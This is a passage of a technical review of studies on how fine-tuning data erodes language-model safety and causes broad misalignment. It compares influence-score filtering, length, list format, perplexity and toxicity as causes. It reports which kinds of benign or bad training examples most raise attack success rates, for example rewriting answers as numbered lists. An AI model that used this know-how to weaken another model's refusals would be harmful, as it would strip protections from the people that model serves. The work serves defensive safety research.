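The table shows the results after the researchers removed a fifth of the career advice, or 1,180 examples. They did twelve training runs on each filtered dataset, so each result is based on 5,280 answers.

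| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

The gap between removing the top and removing the bottom of the ranking was about 15 points for EK-FAC and about 2 for WildGuard. With twelve runs on each side, a 5-point difference exceeds two standard errors if the standard deviation between runs is below about 6 points. A 15-point gap exceeds two standard errors even if the standard deviation is 18. The evidence that EK-FAC's ranking matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that removing its top fifth makes the model safer.

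EK-FAC also produced a larger gap than WildGuard on the other two datasets, with gradient similarity only slightly behind EK-FAC. The close agreement between EK-FAC and gradient similarity is consistent with *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compared 12 scoring methods on seven models and five tasks. It found that methods of the same type were partly interchangeable, but that agreement between different types was low.

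Removing the least influential examples made the model more misaligned, but these examples are still harmful. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on only the least influential 5%, about 20% of the models' answers were misaligned. The same bad advice can therefore increase misalignment when a safe model is trained on it and reduce misalignment when it replaces worse advice.

In all three datasets, length and training loss were little or no help in predicting how removing examples would change misalignment. Removing the longest or shortest examples, or those with the highest or lowest loss, changed misalignment about as much as removing random ones.

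The result for loss also covers perplexity. If ℓ is an example's mean loss per token, its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{\ell}$$

Ranking examples by loss or by perplexity selects the same ones for removal, because a higher loss always means a higher perplexity. An example with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of 7.4, and one with a loss of 3 has 20.1. The rankings match only when the same model computes both and the loss is a mean over tokens, since a summed loss would partly measure length.

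Mean loss and mean perplexity can rank datasets differently, even though loss and perplexity always rank single examples identically. A dataset with two examples at losses of 1 and 3 has a mean loss of 2 and a mean perplexity of 11.4. Another with both examples at a loss of 2.1 has a higher mean loss but a lower mean perplexity of 8.2. A study that compares datasets can therefore reach different conclusions depending on which measure it averages.

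### A narrow range of lengths

The result for length is limited because these answers are all about equally long. GPT-4o wrote them for the same purpose, usually as one short paragraph. The twenty career answers printed in the paper range from 27 to 70 words. By contrast, the average response length in Pandey and colleagues' six datasets ranged from 45.5 to 374 tokens.

A property that varies little in a sample will usually correlate weakly with the outcome there, even if it matters over a wider range. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it is a common problem in testing admission exams. A medical school can compare exam results with later performance only for the applicants it admitted, who mostly did well in the exam. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) reports simulated data in which the exam's correlation with later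 performance was 0.57 among all applicants but 0.37 among the fifth who were admitted. Part of the drop came from using school grades as a second admission criterion. Zimmermann and colleagues call it a fallacy of composition to apply the lower figure to all applicants, because this assumes that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction:

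$$\rho = \frac{(S/s)\,r}{\sqrt{1+r^2\,(S^2/s^2-1)}}$$

Here *r* and *s* are the correlation and the property's standard deviation in the restricted sample, and ρ and *S* are the same quantities over the full range. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter at every point.

Suppose lengths have a standard deviation of 20 tokens in one dataset and 100 tokens across a varied collection. A correlation of 0.70 in the collection would correspond to only 0.19 in the dataset. Someone who looked only at the dataset might dismiss a property that is important in the collection.

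The removal test has the same limit. If lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, removing the longest fifth lowers the mean by 7 tokens. A straight line through Pandey and colleagues' six averages rises by about 0.13 points of ASR per token. If length caused that entire slope, a cut of 7 tokens would lower ASR by about 1 point, and a comparison with twelve runs on each side could easily fail to detect that difference. The two studies measured different behaviours, so the calculation indicates only the rough size of the effect.

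Range restriction does not make length a better explanation of the differences within these datasets. Some of the bad advice did far more damage than the rest, although all of it was about equally long, so a developer who had only this career advice would gain little by filtering it by length. But the result does not show whether a dataset of 400-token answers is riskier than one of 50-token answers.

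### Good and bad advice together

Range restriction affects harmfulness too, because every example in the original datasets is bad advice. Paulo and colleagues widened the range by mixing bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard then distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. This means that, given a random piece of good advice and a random piece of bad advice, WildGuard ranked them in the wrong order about once in 5,000 comparisons, and EK-FAC about once in 12.

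With the wider range of harmfulness, WildGuard was almost as good a filter as EK-FAC. On bad advice alone, removing the examples the same classifier rated most harmful had achieved nothing. That data contained no harmless examples, so the weak results did not mean that harmfulness was unimportant.

The model was slightly safer after filtering with EK-FAC than with WildGuard, even though EK-FAC made more mistakes about which advice was bad. Of every 1,000 examples in the mixture, 500 were bad, and each filter removed 200, so neither could remove all the bad advice. All of WildGuard's 200 were bad, compared with about 192 of EK-FAC's. The model was safer with EK-FAC despite the slightly larger amount of bad advice left in the data, which suggests that the bad examples EK-FAC removed were more damaging on average.

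In Rosser and Lee's risky-finance experiment, each filter could remove as many examples as there were bad ones, so it only had to identify the bad examples, not rank them. The language model judge found nearly all of them. This explains the judge's success, but not why EK-FAC did little better than random removal. The two studies used different data, questions and judges, and got opposite results for EK-FAC, which is a reason to test a scoring method on one's own data before relying on it.

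WildGuard may also represent content ratings poorly. Paulo and colleagues note that its probabilities were not calibrated for ranking bad advice and that there could be a better measure of harmfulness. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about WildGuard than about harmfulness.

### From the bottom of the ranking to the top

Removing the two ends of a ranking doesn't show whether the order in between means anything. A dataset might contain a few very damaging examples, a few that counteract them, and a large middle group of similar examples. To check, Paulo and colleagues sorted the career advice by influence, divided it into ten parts of 590 examples, and trained separate models on each part.

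Training on the most influential part produced misalignment about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential part produced misalignment about 20 points lower. Misalignment generally fell from part to part down the whole ranking, though not at every step, which is good evidence that the middle parts do not all have the same effect. WildGuard's ranking also produced a gradual change, but in most cases a smaller one.

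Even smaller selections are harder to compare because they also mean less training. Training on 1% of the data caused little misalignment, but 1% is only 59 examples, or about four updates at a batch size of 16, and the learning rate took ten updates to reach its maximum. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the number of updates in a full run, the most influential 1%, which consisted of short answers, produced most of the usual misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced almost none.

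Part of this difference may come from how thoroughly the models learned to give bad advice. A model trained on the full career dataset gave bad answers to career questions about 95% of the time. A model trained on only the least influential fifth did so slightly below 80% of the time. The influential examples may be especially likely to spread bad behaviour to other subjects, or they may just teach bad career advice more effectively.

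Kowal and colleagues also found that examples with the same label differed in their effects. Models trained on only the top 10% to 20% of their half-harmful mixtures were often more "evil" than models trained on the full mixtures. This is weaker evidence than the tenfold test that harmful examples differ from one another, because selecting from the top also removes most of the harmless half. The tenfold test used only bad advice, so removing harmless examples can't explain its result.

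Ranking training examples may not help with many other behaviours. Rosser and Lee used a judge, a probe, activations and EK-FAC to score 25,000 ordinary training examples for seven behaviours, including using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% or 25% generally worked no better than removing random examples, except for refusals. They suspect that the model had already acquired most of these behaviours in earlier training and that almost any chat data would bring them out. The exception matters for safety because it suggests that refusals depend more on particular examples than a model's general style does.

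### What the influential examples share

To find out what makes the influential examples damaging, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing training examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence scores, so none of the ratings captured everything that EK-FAC had found.

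The printed examples fit this description. One of the most influential answers recommends learning COBOL or getting a typewriting certificate to succeed in technology. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer who had asked for an advanced one, which is unhelpful but poses little danger.

Removing examples by length had little or no effect. A reader of these examples could still easily and wrongly conclude that short answers are more damaging, because the ten high-influence answers average 41 words and the ten low-influence answers average 54. Overconfident answers may be shorter because they contain fewer qualifications, in which case length would only weakly indicate the overconfidence that matters.

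Wang and colleagues compared whole datasets and found that models became slightly more misaligned, on average, after training on subtly wrong advice than after training on obviously wrong advice. But within Paulo and colleagues' datasets, the clearly wrong examples tended to have more influence. Someone who knew only the dataset averages might remove the subtle examples first and leave the more influential ones behind.

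The contrast suggests a reversal but doesn't establish one, because Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-4o, while Paulo and colleagues used LoRA on OLMo. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues replaced with new samples before calculating misalignment. This replacement could account for some of the small difference between the datasets.

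Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing hypothesis about which characteristic of the data increases misalignment. The cause could be a property they did not rate or a combination of several properties. It may also lie in interactions between examples, which their scores do not measure. Sindlinger and colleagues chose to study grammar and facts that particular sentences seemed likely to teach, and found that interactions played a considerable part even in learning these.

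### Scoring and testing with the same questions

The influence scores had an advantage over length and WildGuard because Paulo and colleagues calculated them from a misaligned model's answers to the same 44 questions they later used to test the retrained models.

To see how much this mattered, they calculated the scores from only 22 of the questions and repeated the tenfold test on all 44. The results were very similar. Half of the test questions had still been used for scoring, but if the ranking had worked only for those 22, the differences between the ten parts should have shrunk by about half.

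In a stricter check, the researchers divided the questions into three groups covering everyday advice, safety, and the model's character and opinions. Scores based on one group also predicted misalignment on the others, and matching the groups helped only slightly. These checks make it unlikely that the ranking worked only because the researchers reused the questions.

The influence scores had a second advantage because they came from a model that had already trained on the bad advice, whereas a developer could use WildGuard or a word count before any training. The comparison shows which ranking best identifies damaging examples after the damage is visible. This is easier than predicting the damage.

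### Rankings that change with the model

An answer's word count and WildGuard rating are the same whichever model trains on it. If influence depended mainly on such a fixed property, different models should rank the examples similarly. Paulo and colleagues tested this with ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with about 1 billion to 14 billion weights.

All ten models became misaligned after training on the same bad advice. In every model, removing the most influential fifth of the examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But which examples fell in each group varied between models. On the car advice, the influence scores of most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and education advice, some pairs had correlations that were near zero or negative.

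Negative correlations limit how much any fixed property can explain. Suppose a property has a correlation of *r* with the influence scores of each of two models. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

$$\rho = r^2 + (1-r^2)\,c$$

where *c* is the correlation between the parts that the property leaves unexplained. Since *c* cannot be below −1, it follows that

$$r \le \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

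If two models' scores have a correlation of −0.2, for example, no fixed property, such as length, can have a correlation above 0.63 with both. Length could still predict one model's scores well, but it would then predict the other's less well. This limit does not apply to training loss, because each model has its own loss on a text.

Random variation can explain only part of the disagreement. Scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. If 0.8 is typical, dividing by it to correct for this noise raises the correlations for the car advice from 0.3–0.6 to about 0.4–0.75, still well short of full agreement. But the scores are estimates, and the method could make different errors on different models, so a low correlation between scores doesn't prove that the true effects differ as much as the scores do.

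Retraining gives more direct evidence. Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data using scores from other models. This generally helped, but the difference in results between removing the highest-ranked data and removing the lowest-ranked data was smaller than with OLMo's own scores. They found the same pattern when they retrained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores did not clearly transfer better within a model family than between families. They could also transfer better in one direction than in the other, even between two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

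The bad examples therefore seem to have some effects that many models share and others that depend on the model. A fixed property of the examples could explain the shared effects. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* found these large enough to be useful. Scores from a model with 1 billion weights also identified influential examples for three other models, some much larger, although the benefit varied. A developer might use a small model for a first ranking that takes little compute, then check the ranking by retraining the target model.

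In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found closer agreement when they compared whole training sets. They trained language models of different sizes from scratch on ten datasets and measured their losses on six tests. Ranking the datasets by loss generally gave much the same order for models with 57 million weights as for models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less computation. The agreement was weaker on two question-answering tests, especially for the smallest models.

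These results are consistent with the disagreement over bad advice, because the ten datasets differed from one another far more than 5,900 pieces of career advice do. The results also came from models of a similar design with no earlier training, whereas the OLMo, Qwen and Llama models had each learned from different data before fine-tuning. Models with different earlier training could agree about which dataset is riskier and still disagree about which of its examples do the most damage.

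## Testing whether a property itself weakens safety

After ranking examples by their effect on safety, researchers usually read the ones at the top and look for what they have in common. If many of them are lists, that is still only a correlation, now across examples instead of datasets. The lists may also differ from other answers in length or source, so the list format may not be what weakens safety.

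The highest-ranked examples also mean little without comparison to the rest of the dataset. Finding 45 list requests among the top 100 would be unremarkable if 45% of the whole dataset were list requests.

### When the score creates the pattern

A scoring method can favour a property for reasons unrelated to safety. Self-influence, for example, measures how strongly training on an example affects the loss on that same example. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that selecting examples by the uncorrected score yielded mostly very short answers.

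*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why gradient scores tend to be higher for short answers. It measured the loss on each token of answers from Dolly. The first token is hard to predict because an answer can begin in many ways, and the end marker is hard to predict when it comes after only a few words. These two high losses raise the mean more in a short answer than in a long one. Suppose the first and last tokens each have a loss of 8 and every other token has a loss of 1.5. The mean loss is then 4.75 for a 4-token answer and 1.63 for a 100-token answer. Higher losses tend to produce larger gradients, so the short answer gets a higher score regardless of its effect on safety.

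Their own score compares the update from a training example with the directions in which harmful training and safety training move the weights. They used it to rank Dolly examples and divide them into five groups of 1,000, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each group. When they didn't correct for the size of the updates, the top group had answers averaging 12 tokens and gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.1%, compared with 41.3% for the middle group. When they scaled all updates to the same size, ASR fell steadily from 71.3% for the top group to 2.6% for the bottom group. When they ranked the examples by length alone, the group with the shortest answers, about three tokens on average, gave the lowest ASR of all, at 1.8%.

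The choice of reference examples can create a pattern too. The filter that Reddy and colleagues used to make SafeTulu removed English conversations from WildChat at 1.46 times the average rate for that subset. In Aya, a multilingual subset, the figure was 1.73. They suggest that Tulu 3's unusually clean data may explain this. Another possibility is that the unsafe reference responses were in English, so English training examples had gradients more similar to theirs. Translating the references and scoring the data again would help show which explanation is right.

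### Rewriting the same answers

A better test changes the property and keeps everything else as similar as possible. If *T*(*D*) is the dataset *D* after a change *T* to its answers, the effect of the change on a safety metric *m* is

$$m(\theta^*(T(D))) - m(\theta^*(D))$$

Unlike in a removal test, every example stays in the dataset with its original request, and only the answer changes.

In 2024, He and colleagues tested whether list format itself weakens safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, often by adding little more than numbers. In one case, they only added "1." before a short essay about voting. They also ran a weaker test using lists and maths problems that were already in Alpaca.

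| 100 training examples | ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.6 points |
| Random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 points |
| Existing lists | 39.4% | 7.0 points |
| Existing maths problems | 56.3% | 10.0 points |

Rewriting the answers raised ASR by 42.5 points, more than nine standard errors with five runs per version. The requests and nearly all the words stayed the same, so differences in topic or source can't explain the result. Length can't explain much of it either, since rewriting added only a few characters.

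The existing list examples are less informative because they differ from random examples in the content of their requests as well as in format. He et al. found them by searching the requests for phrases such as "Give a list of", which doesn't guarantee a numbered answer. Of the five list examples printed in their paper, four separate the items with commas instead of numbering them. This could explain why essays that began with "1." did more damage than real lists.

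The maths result is harder to interpret. He et al. did not rewrite any maths answers, and they note that the harm depends on which problems they choose. Even within GSM8K, which contains only maths problems, the attack success rate ranged from 18.3% to 53.4% depending on which 100 examples they used. Many of Alpaca's maths answers are also very short. A controlled test could keep each question and its solution the same but write the answer as a bare number, a sentence or a series of steps.

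The list experiment shows that the rewriting weakened safety, but not which part of it was responsible. The model may have learned to begin its replies with a first step, as He and colleagues suggest. But the numbers also made the openings of the training answers more uniform, and they probably raised the perplexity of the essays, because an essay that begins with "1." is slightly odd. Starting all the answers with "Answer:" would help separate these explanations, because if that weakened safety as much, numbering would not be the cause.

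The size of the effect may also depend on which harmful requests are used in the test. Several of those printed in the paper are for steps or a tutorial, so a numbered answer suits them. He et al. tested the rewriting on only one model, now old, and newer models might respond differently.

### Why the findings about length conflict

Zhang and colleagues, who developed DataShield, compared the 1,000 Dolly examples with the highest risk scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. For all three of their models, the high-risk answers were clearly longer. But the high-risk group also had more brainstorming and open questions, while the low-risk group had more classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. A question about a passage often needs only a short factual answer, so length may just reflect the type of task. Content may also matter, since one of the high-risk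 answers printed in the paper explains how to fake a fever to skip school.

The highest-ranked examples in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* also had long answers, but these were typically written point by point. Given He and colleagues' experiment, the list format is at least as plausible an explanation as the length.

SafeTulu provides weak evidence in the other direction. Reddy and colleagues compared the removed and kept examples in 11 large subsets of Tulu 3. The removed examples were 20% to 40% shorter than the kept ones in six subsets and 3% to 5% shorter in three. They were 3% longer in CodeAlpaca and 11% longer in WildChat.

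These results can all be correct. Length correlates with different things in different datasets, such as open questions in Dolly and perhaps easier problems in a maths collection. Reddy and colleagues also measured whole examples, while Zhang and colleagues measured only the answers, so a long answer to a short question could count as long in Zhang's study but average in Reddy's.

The scores may contribute to the disagreement. If the harmful answers used to build DataShield's compliance direction were much longer than the refusals, the direction would partly reflect length, and long training answers would score higher just for being long. Zhang and colleagues could check this by building the direction from harmful answers and refusals of equal length.

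The measure of safety can also make short training answers look dangerous, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues found when Llama Guard labelled incoherent one-letter replies unsafe. But when Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a version of Llama Guard, their shortest Dolly answers gave the lowest ASR. Dolly's short answers are more varied than single letters, which may have left the model better able to refuse in words.

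Length is also an inconsistent guide to which safety examples to add. *DataRx* (2026) ranks such examples by how useful they should be during fine-tuning. The highest-ranked responses were usually short and some of the lowest-ranked were longer, but the paper concludes that length does not reliably indicate an example's value.

None of these studies changed the length of an answer. Nor did Pandey and colleagues, who found a positive correlation across six datasets, or Paulo and colleagues, who found that length helped little in filtering bad advice. Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of safe and risky advice, but they were testing how quickly safe data could repair a misaligned model.

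To separate length from format, a researcher could write four versions of the answers to the same 1,000 requests: short and plain, short and numbered, long and plain, and long and numbered. The effect of length is then

$$\frac{(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{long, plain}} + \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{long, numbered}}) - (\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{short, plain}} + \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{short, numbered}})}{2}$$

With *k* runs per version and a standard deviation of σ between runs, this estimate has a standard error of σ/√*k*. If σ is 5 points and each version has eight runs, the standard error is about 1.8 points. If long answers seem to weaken safety only because many of them are lists, the long version without lists should weaken it no more than the short version without lists.

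Length is difficult to change by itself because a longer answer must contain something extra. A researcher could lengthen one set of answers by adding useful detail and another by repeating their existing content. Length would be a more plausible cause if both sets weakened safety than if only the detailed answers did.

Long answers also give the model more tokens to learn from, and they count for more when the training loss is an average over all the tokens in a batch. Repeating the comparison with equal numbers of tokens would help control for this. The judge should rate coherence separately from harm, so that a meaningless reply doesn't count as a dangerous one.

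### Patterns in the data removed from Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues looked for other patterns by comparing how often words and word pairs appeared in removed and kept examples within each subset, so differences between sources could not produce a pattern. Many subsets showed no clear pattern. In the others, they used the most distinctive words to identify broader features, then calculated how often the filter removed examples with each feature.

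| Subset | Feature | Removal rate relative to subset average |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Python error message | 1.71 |
| PersonaHub | Request to write a Python function | 1.74 |
| PersonaHub | Modelling with calculus | 0.51 |
| CodeAlpaca | Discussion of software architecture | 1.75 |
| CodeAlpaca | Runnable code in the answer | 0.89 |
| OpenMath GSM8K | Long repeating decimal | 0.36 |
| PersonaMath | Algebraic manipulation | 0.70 |

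From these patterns, they suggest that two kinds of data may weaken safety. One is tool-execution failures, in which a solution runs code, gets an error message and tries again. The other is narrative arithmetic, which works through quantities in a prose story instead of setting up equations. As a broader explanation, they suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately.

The table doesn't fit that explanation neatly. The filter was more likely than average to remove requests for a Python function in PersonaHub, but slightly less likely to remove answers with runnable code in CodeAlpaca. It also disproportionately removed long discussions of software architecture, which are hardly more direct than a short function. Reddy and colleagues don't claim that any of these features causes a loss of safety.

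The first test proposed for the error messages is to remove only the NuminaMath examples that contain them, retrain the model and see whether the attack success rate (ASR) falls. A useful control would remove the same number of error-free NuminaMath examples of similar length. If ASR fell further than in the control, the examples with error messages would matter as a group. But the cause could still be something else those examples share, such as the kind of problem that leads to failed code.

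A rewriting test could then keep every problem but replace the failed attempt with working code. If removing the examples lowered ASR but repairing the code did not, the error messages would probably not be the cause. The repaired solutions would be shorter, so another version should add a harmless explanation to match the original length.

Narrative arithmetic is easier to isolate because the solution to a problem can be written correctly either as a story ("Ana had 12 apples and gave away 5, so she has 7 left") or as an equation ("Let *x* be the number left. Then *x* = 12 − 5 = 7"). Training separate models on matched sets of the two forms would show whether the narrative form itself affects safety.

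### Toxic wording and harmful help

Toxicity is harder to test because it can refer to a text's language or to what the text helps someone do. A rude answer about baking may be toxic but harmless, while polite instructions for breaking into a bank account are dangerous. To separate the two, a researcher could write polite and rude versions of both a helpful answer and a refusal for each of a set of harmful requests. If toxic language weakens safety by itself, training on the rude refusals should leave a model less safe than training on the polite ones. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

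The closest evidence suggests that what the answer does matters more than how toxic the text sounds. Qi and colleagues made a fine-tuned model safer by adding harmful requests paired with refusals, so harmful language in a request is not enough to weaken safety. Toxic wording is not necessary for harm either, because training on insecure code with no openly harmful statements caused broad misalignment. Toxic wording could still add to the harm in other datasets.

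An experiment that ranked existing examples by safety gives more support to harmful content as an explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained to rate safety to divide Alpaca and Dolly examples into five groups, then fine-tuned three models on each group. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the group rated least safe led to the highest ASR. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the ASR was 59.8% for that group and 14.9%, 4.6%, 13.8% and 5.5% for the others, in order of rating.

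The large gap between the first group and the rest would fit a threshold effect, in which a small number of questionable answers cause most of the loss of safety. That explanation also fits the fake-fever example, which shows that Dolly is not entirely harmless. But this evidence has the same limitation as He and colleagues' existing lists, because the least safe group may also contain different tasks. Replacing the unsafe advice in those answers with safe advice of similar length, and then retraining, would test the effect of the content more directly.

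### Perplexity

Perplexity depends on both the model and the text, so a researcher can change it by keeping the text and choosing another model. Most experiments have changed the text instead. Fraser and colleagues came close to testing perplexity when they compared original answers with a model's own answers, but the two sets of answers probably differed in other ways too.

*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) altered the wording of training requests, for example by shuffling words, which should make them less predictable. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B were less toxic when every training request was altered. Llama-70B improved when 75% were altered, while Qwen-72B did better with the original requests. This is evidence against a simple rule that unexpected text makes models worse. However, ToxiGen doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests,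 and shuffling the words also makes a request harder to understand.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, varied the safety training data instead of the later fine-tuning data. They suspected that models forget standard refusals easily because they are unlikely text with little connection to the request. Before training on four harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B had a loss of 6.74 (a perplexity of about 850) on a fixed refusal, 7.09 (about 1,200) on an unrelated fixed string and 1.23 (about 3.4) on natural safe responses written for each prompt. The refusal's gradient was also eight times as large as that of the natural responses. A score that doesn't correct for gradient size could therefore favour high-perplexity text regardless of its effect on safety.

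The researchers then gave several models safety training and fine-tuned them further on benign data. The table compares the original answers in three safety datasets with natural answers that explain why a request is harmful. It shows the share of harmful replies before and after the further fine-tuning.

| Safety dataset | Answers | Perplexity | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
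| Do Not Answer | Original | 2.37 | 46.5% | 63.8% |
| Do Not Answer | Natural | 2.52 | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| SorryBench | Original | 7.39 | 18.3% | 73.2% |
| SorryBench | Natural | 2.78 | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| BeaverTails | Original | 6.54 | 37.7% | 68.7% |
| BeaverTails | Natural | 3.58 | 35.1% | 60.6% |

The models trained on natural answers ended up safer in all three cases. But on Do Not Answer, the natural answers had slightly higher perplexity, so low perplexity can't explain their advantage. On Do Not Answer and SorryBench, the models trained on natural answers were already safer before the further fine-tuning, and their lead then shrank. Their lead grew only on BeaverTails, from 2.7 to 8.1 points.

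Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues tested nine kinds of safety answer on each dataset. Across the nine, the correlation between perplexity and the final share of harmful replies was 0.43 for Do Not Answer, 0.69 for SorryBench and 0.11 for BeaverTails. They measured perplexity on the trained models' replies, so it depends partly on the training and not only on the data. They treat perplexity as a practical proxy for how well a safety answer fits the original model.

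A cleaner test would match the answers on length, because short answers tend to have higher perplexity. Another model could write several correct answers of similar length to each Alpaca question. The researcher would build one dataset from answers with high perplexity under Llama but low perplexity under Qwen, and a second dataset with the reverse. Both models would be fine-tuned on each dataset separately. If perplexity itself weakens safety, Llama should lose more of its refusals after training on the first dataset, and Qwen after training on the second. If both models lose more after training on the same dataset, the cause is more likely to be a property of the text that does not depend on the model, such as style.
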